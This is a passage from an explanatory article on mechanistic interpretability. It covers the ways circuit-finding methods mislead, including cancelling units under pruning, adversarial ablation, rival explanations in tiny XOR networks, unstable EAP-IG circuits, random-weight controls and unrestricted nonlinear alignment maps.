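Keeping only A, or only C, reproduces the full network's output exactly. A search for the smallest circuit with the right output will therefore return just one of these units, even though removing any one of the three from the full network changes its output.

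The standard scores don't detect this problem. The circuit with only A has a faithfulness of (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1. Ablating A and keeping B and C gives 0, so its completeness is 0, which is also a perfect score. The circuit with only C gets the same two scores. Passing tests of both sufficiency and necessity, as Gao and colleagues' circuits did, therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

Separate circuits may also fail when researchers combine them. If researchers select A for one prompt and C for another, a combined circuit that keeps both gives 2 instead of 1.

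Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into unusual states should hurt performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable when the ablated nodes are chosen without regard to performance, but pruning selects for performance and so can find the exceptions. Even with only 1,000 candidate nodes, there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible circuits of 30 nodes, so an extremely rare accident can still occur in many of them. The penalty on size adds to the problem because it favors a small circuit that benefits from a cancellation over a larger one that includes all the units involved. Drori cites earlier studies in which similar masks performed well on image tasks even in networks with random weights.

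Learned pruning found much smaller circuits than selecting nodes by gradient attribution at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. They present this as an advantage, which is probably partly true because gradient scores miss important nodes. But some of the difference could come from sets of nodes that reach the target loss by accident, which only a direct search would find.

### How far the criticism reaches

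Drori's method differed slightly from that of Gao and colleagues, who set pruned nodes to their averages (mean ablation). Drori set them to zero (zero ablation) because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post, however, had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Switching to mean ablation doesn't eliminate cancellation, because if A, B and C all average zero over the training data, it gives the same table as zero ablation.

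Drori also stresses that the results are about pruning, not about training models with sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights in sparse models, including a model from Gao and colleagues, and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, which isn't true of dense models. A sparse network may therefore be easier to understand than a dense one even if a particular circuit extracted from it is wrong.

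Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits because the graphs' pruning doesn't directly optimise task performance. But he says someone should check this, especially by looking for cases where a graph wrongly predicts what the model will do on new prompts.

Another commenter, who works on decomposing networks' parameters, suspected that cancellation might also affect recent work on neurons, but had not verified this. The comment doesn't name a study, but the January 2026 paper on Llama by Arora and colleagues is a likely candidate. It ranked neurons with one backward pass instead of searching for a set that performs well, so it was less likely to select neurons that perform well by accident. But it scored each circuit by mean-ablating all the other neurons at once, so cancellation among those neurons could still raise the score. The risk seems greater for Matryoshka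 attribution, the later method that trains its scores directly on performance, although requiring the same scores to work for circuits of many sizes should exclude some circuits that perform well by accident.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The same commenter proposed testing a circuit by ablating different combinations of the units outside it. If those units don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them are ablated. In the example, a circuit of A alone fails this test because ablating only B gives 2 and ablating only C gives 0. Only the circuit with all three units passes.

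There are too many combinations to try them all, so researchers can choose them at random or use an optimiser to find the most damaging one (adversarial ablation). Random choices can miss the problem if researchers look only at averages. When B and C each run at a random strength between 0 and 1, the output of A − B + C averages 1, the correct value, but varies from trial to trial.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use both kinds of ablation to train a parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a subcomponent with importance g, its strength during an ablation is

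strength = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent always runs at full strength. If g = 0, its strength is r, which the researchers draw at random or let the optimiser choose. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importance values so that the output stays close to the original while few subcomponents count as important.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, of which about 205 were important at an average token. The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights, so unlike a transcoder's features, they can't represent calculations that the original architecture couldn't perform.

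An adversary that can freely choose the strength of each unit on every input would reject good explanations too. Suppose 100 unimportant units each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the output, half of them each way, so their effects cancel. Running them at random strengths typically changes the output by about 0.03, but removing all the negative ones changes it by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of inputs when they evaluate the decomposition. Small effects that raise the output on one input are then likely to lower it on another, while a real flaw should show up on many inputs.

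They have no fully satisfactory answer to how strict the test should be. Their decomposition holds up moderately well under about 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, but the divergence reaches 40.2 after 320 steps. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations people expect to perform.

### A test on attribution graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs whose nodes are subcomponents. They calculated each edge as a direct effect, as usual, but multiplied it by the source's importance. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They selected the nodes for one graph by removing everything else completely, and for another by random and adversarial ablation.

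| Graph | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With the rest at random strengths | With the rest set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller graph is easy to read. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward through attention, and the other runs from the verb "lost" to subcomponents that promote a pronoun. Its six subcomponents almost exactly match the strongest ones in the two main paths of the larger graph, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The smaller graph therefore seems to reflect part of what the network actually does. But it omits the computation that suppresses other answers, which is unnecessary once everything that would produce those answers has been removed.

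The smaller graph's score of 0.895 is already a reason to doubt it, because a faithful account of the model should give "her" a probability near 0.586. The 150-node graph also gives too high a probability when everything else is removed, and too low a probability under the adversarial test, so Bushnaq and colleagues consider it incomplete too. The adversarial test favours the larger graph because they used the same kind of test to select its nodes. Random ablation alone didn't find a robust graph, since the 14 subcomponents it selected again gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under the adversarial test.

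A second example compares a graph with an ablation in the original model. After an opening angle bracket and the letters u and v, the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. At the last token, removing the subcomponents that write the output of the first of three important attention layers lowers this to 0.015. In a graph of 158 subcomponents with everything else removed, the same ablation leaves the probability at about 1.000, which wrongly implies that the ablated subcomponents don't matter. When the adversary controls everything else, the ablation lowers the probability to 0.021. This match with the original model is weaker evidence than it seems, because an adversary makes large drops likely anyway.

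Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. But their result doesn't show whether Drori was right about attribution graphs, because they chose the nodes of both graphs for "her" by optimising the probability of that word. Anthropic's graphs and the Llama graph for Dallas instead keep nodes whose calculated influence passes a threshold. A direct test would hold the 257 neurons of the Dallas graph at their normal activations, let an adversary ablate any combination of the other neurons, and measure how often the model still names the right city across many questions about capitals.

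## Small networks in which every possible circuit can be checked

Llama has too many possible circuits to test, so a researcher who finds one that works can't know how many others would also work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every circuit. One network with six hidden neurons had more than 45,000 explanations that perfectly met the criteria they took from existing research.

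### Two ways to search

That network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections. An explanation here is an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, together with a mapping that assigns the gates to neurons.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept it if it made no errors on the test data. They then interpreted each remaining circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they chose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1, and looked for a logic gate that computes the same value from the values of the neurons feeding into it.

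The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, using the interchange interventions described earlier. For example, the algorithm might have a variable that is 1 when at least one input is 1. Researchers run the network on inputs 0 and 1, set the neurons that supposedly hold this variable to the values they take on inputs 0 and 0, and check that the output falls from 1 to 0. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to test, and a mapping from variables to neurons passes only if every swap gives the predicted output for every variable.

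The first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Some of these circuits may give the right answer only by accident, as in the earlier example of units that cancel. For the second strategy, the researchers tried just two algorithms on this network. Both passed, with a total of 159 different mappings. In another network of the same size, they tried all 56 XOR formulas that their rules allowed, and four passed.

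### One circuit with 24 interpretations

A circuit from that other network shows where the large numbers come from. Its output depends on two second-layer neurons, labeled P and Q in the table below.

| Inputs | P | Q, with a low threshold | Q, with a high threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q's activation falls into three levels, so the threshold between 0 and 1 can go in two places. With the high threshold, Q equals the answer, so one interpretation is that the output copies Q and ignores P. The output is also always the opposite of P, so another is that it negates P and ignores Q. With the low threshold, a third interpretation is that the output checks whether Q is 1 and P is 0. All three fit every input, and Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of this circuit.

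Swapping a single activation would distinguish the first two interpretations. The test runs the circuit on inputs 0 and 1, where the output is 1, and replaces P's activation with its value from inputs 0 and 0. The output would fall to 0 if it comes from P alone and stay at 1 if it comes from Q alone. An output in between would mean that both neurons contribute and that neither interpretation is right. The criteria for the first strategy don't include this test, because they only require the gates to match the activations on ordinary inputs.

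No intervention can distinguish some other pairs. Two of the four formulas that passed in this network are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". Their mappings use the same two neurons but swap the meanings of 0 and 1. Whatever values a researcher gives those neurons, both formulas predict the same output, so they are one explanation written in two ways. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude trivial relabelling, but this pair suggests that some remains in their counts for the second strategy.

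### Rival circuits with the same score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by largely the same group, gives a simple example in which the circuits themselves differ. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. As in the earlier examples of neurons that do the same job, a circuit containing only A or only B always gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they are the same size and exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged.

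| Test | Full network | Circuit of A | Circuit of B | Circuit of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A, and setting A to 1 rules out the circuit containing only B. Only the circuit with both neurons passes every test, so both smaller circuits are incomplete.

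Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because a backup pathway may work only in certain contexts.

### Larger networks and different training

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings for chosen algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanation. Some increase is expected because the number of possible sets of connections grows from about a thousand to about a trillion. The counts of interpretations are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly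 one mapping.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks allow fewer rival explanations. Training to the lowest losses modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed but didn't change the number of mappings per algorithm.

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The number of algorithms and mappings hardly changed.

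Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which are as small as those in the XOR network, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. The researchers accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

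### Whether EAP-IG keeps finding the same circuit

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether a method returns the same circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP-IG, which scores edges with averaged gradients. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, and found a circuit for each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. For example, two 10-edge circuits that share 8 edges score 8/12, or 0.67.

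| Model | Choosing the right name | Completing a later year | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | Not listed | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Only one of these eight averages reaches 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. Circuits from newly generated prompts and from paraphrases were more alike, averaging about 0.8, but the circuits also differed in quality, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. On the name task, the circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under resampling, but on only 15% with newly generated prompts. Instability among circuits that perform so badly is weak evidence about whether several good explanations exist.

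Changing the method's settings gave clearer evidence of rival circuits. On the task of completing a later year, six of seven settings produced circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama with an error of 19% or 20%. Two of these circuits, one with 10 edges and the other with 28, shared only three edges (Jaccard index 0.086).

Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With plain edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves an error of about 5% in the average, but even an error that small can move an edge across the cutoff for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results could mean that several circuits are equally good, but don't prove it,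 because more data or better estimates might remove some of the variation.

### Tests against random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) had earlier applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits. The strictest tests check whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often, whether the network's performance without the circuit is independent of the full model's performance, and whether every edge in the circuit matters more than a randomly added one.

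| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing relevant outside | Has no unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Repeating a sequence from earlier in the text | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Completing Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Choosing the right name | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Completing a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

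The first test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit or the model outscores the other, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the first two tests means only that they found no difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

They also compared each circuit with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their performance was not due to chance. But removing about 20% of the edges in the name circuit, or about half of those in the year circuit, did not reduce faithfulness much. None of these tests checks whether a second circuit would do equally well.

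### Controls with untrained networks

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. They had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for neural networks, which is to apply the interpretability method to copies of the network with random weights and see whether it still produces an explanation.

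If T is a score for how well an explanation fits, and researchers calculate it for the trained network and for B randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

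The experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can find it even if the network has learned nothing about the task.

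A network with random weights still performs real calculations, and an attribution graph could describe them correctly and predict the effects of ablations. A high score on this control therefore wouldn't make the graph wrong. The control would be a better test of the labels. If researchers could assemble equally convincing groups of neurons for Dallas, Texas and Austin from a randomised copy of Llama, the labels in the original graph would be poor evidence of what the model had learned.

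Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, use a partly trained version of the model, or shuffle the labels. Each control tests a different alternative explanation. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The searches in tiny networks assigned each variable to particular neurons. Researchers studying larger models often let a variable spread across a whole layer. They use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between inputs, then convert the result back into activations. Most studies restrict this map to linear functions, such as rotations.

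Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some set of activations that would produce each possible output.
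- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The interventions in the proof use only values that some input, or some earlier swap, would produce. The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. Since no layer loses information about the input, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input and compute any variable in any algorithm. Since every output is reachable from every layer, the map can also convert the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the algorithm's predicted output, so the map itself performs the computation attributed to the network.

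Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for choosing the right name. Nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

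The theorem guarantees that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that it works on new data. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the nonlinear map's accuracy was low. In a separate experiment with a small network, the maps also failed to match an algorithm that starts by copying the first input, and their accuracy stayed near 50%. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches.

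The theorem doesn't apply to graphs whose nodes are single neurons, because fixing the units in advance removes the freedom the proof relies on. Researchers regain some freedom when they group neurons by hand or choose a different steering strength for each group, but far less than an unrestricted map allows.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Descriptions of a network at different levels of detail can all be true. For example, "at least one input but not both" and a list of every neuron's activation can both describe the XOR network correctly. Méloux and colleagues accept this, so they compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. The claims that the answer comes from P and that it comes from Q are two such explanations, and they can't both be right.

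Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. This is a good answer for competing explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, like the two relabelled formulas. It doesn't help with the circuits of A and B, because someone who trusted the circuit of A and removed A to stop a behaviour would find that the behaviour continued.

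Researchers can also defend restricting what counts as an explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this if they report the restriction as an assumption. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the accuracy of these maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, but they say they can't justify this preference formally. The case for single neurons is somewhat better because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. That justifies using neurons as nodes, but it doesn't show which neurons the circuit needs. Only intervening on neurons A and B showed that it needs both.
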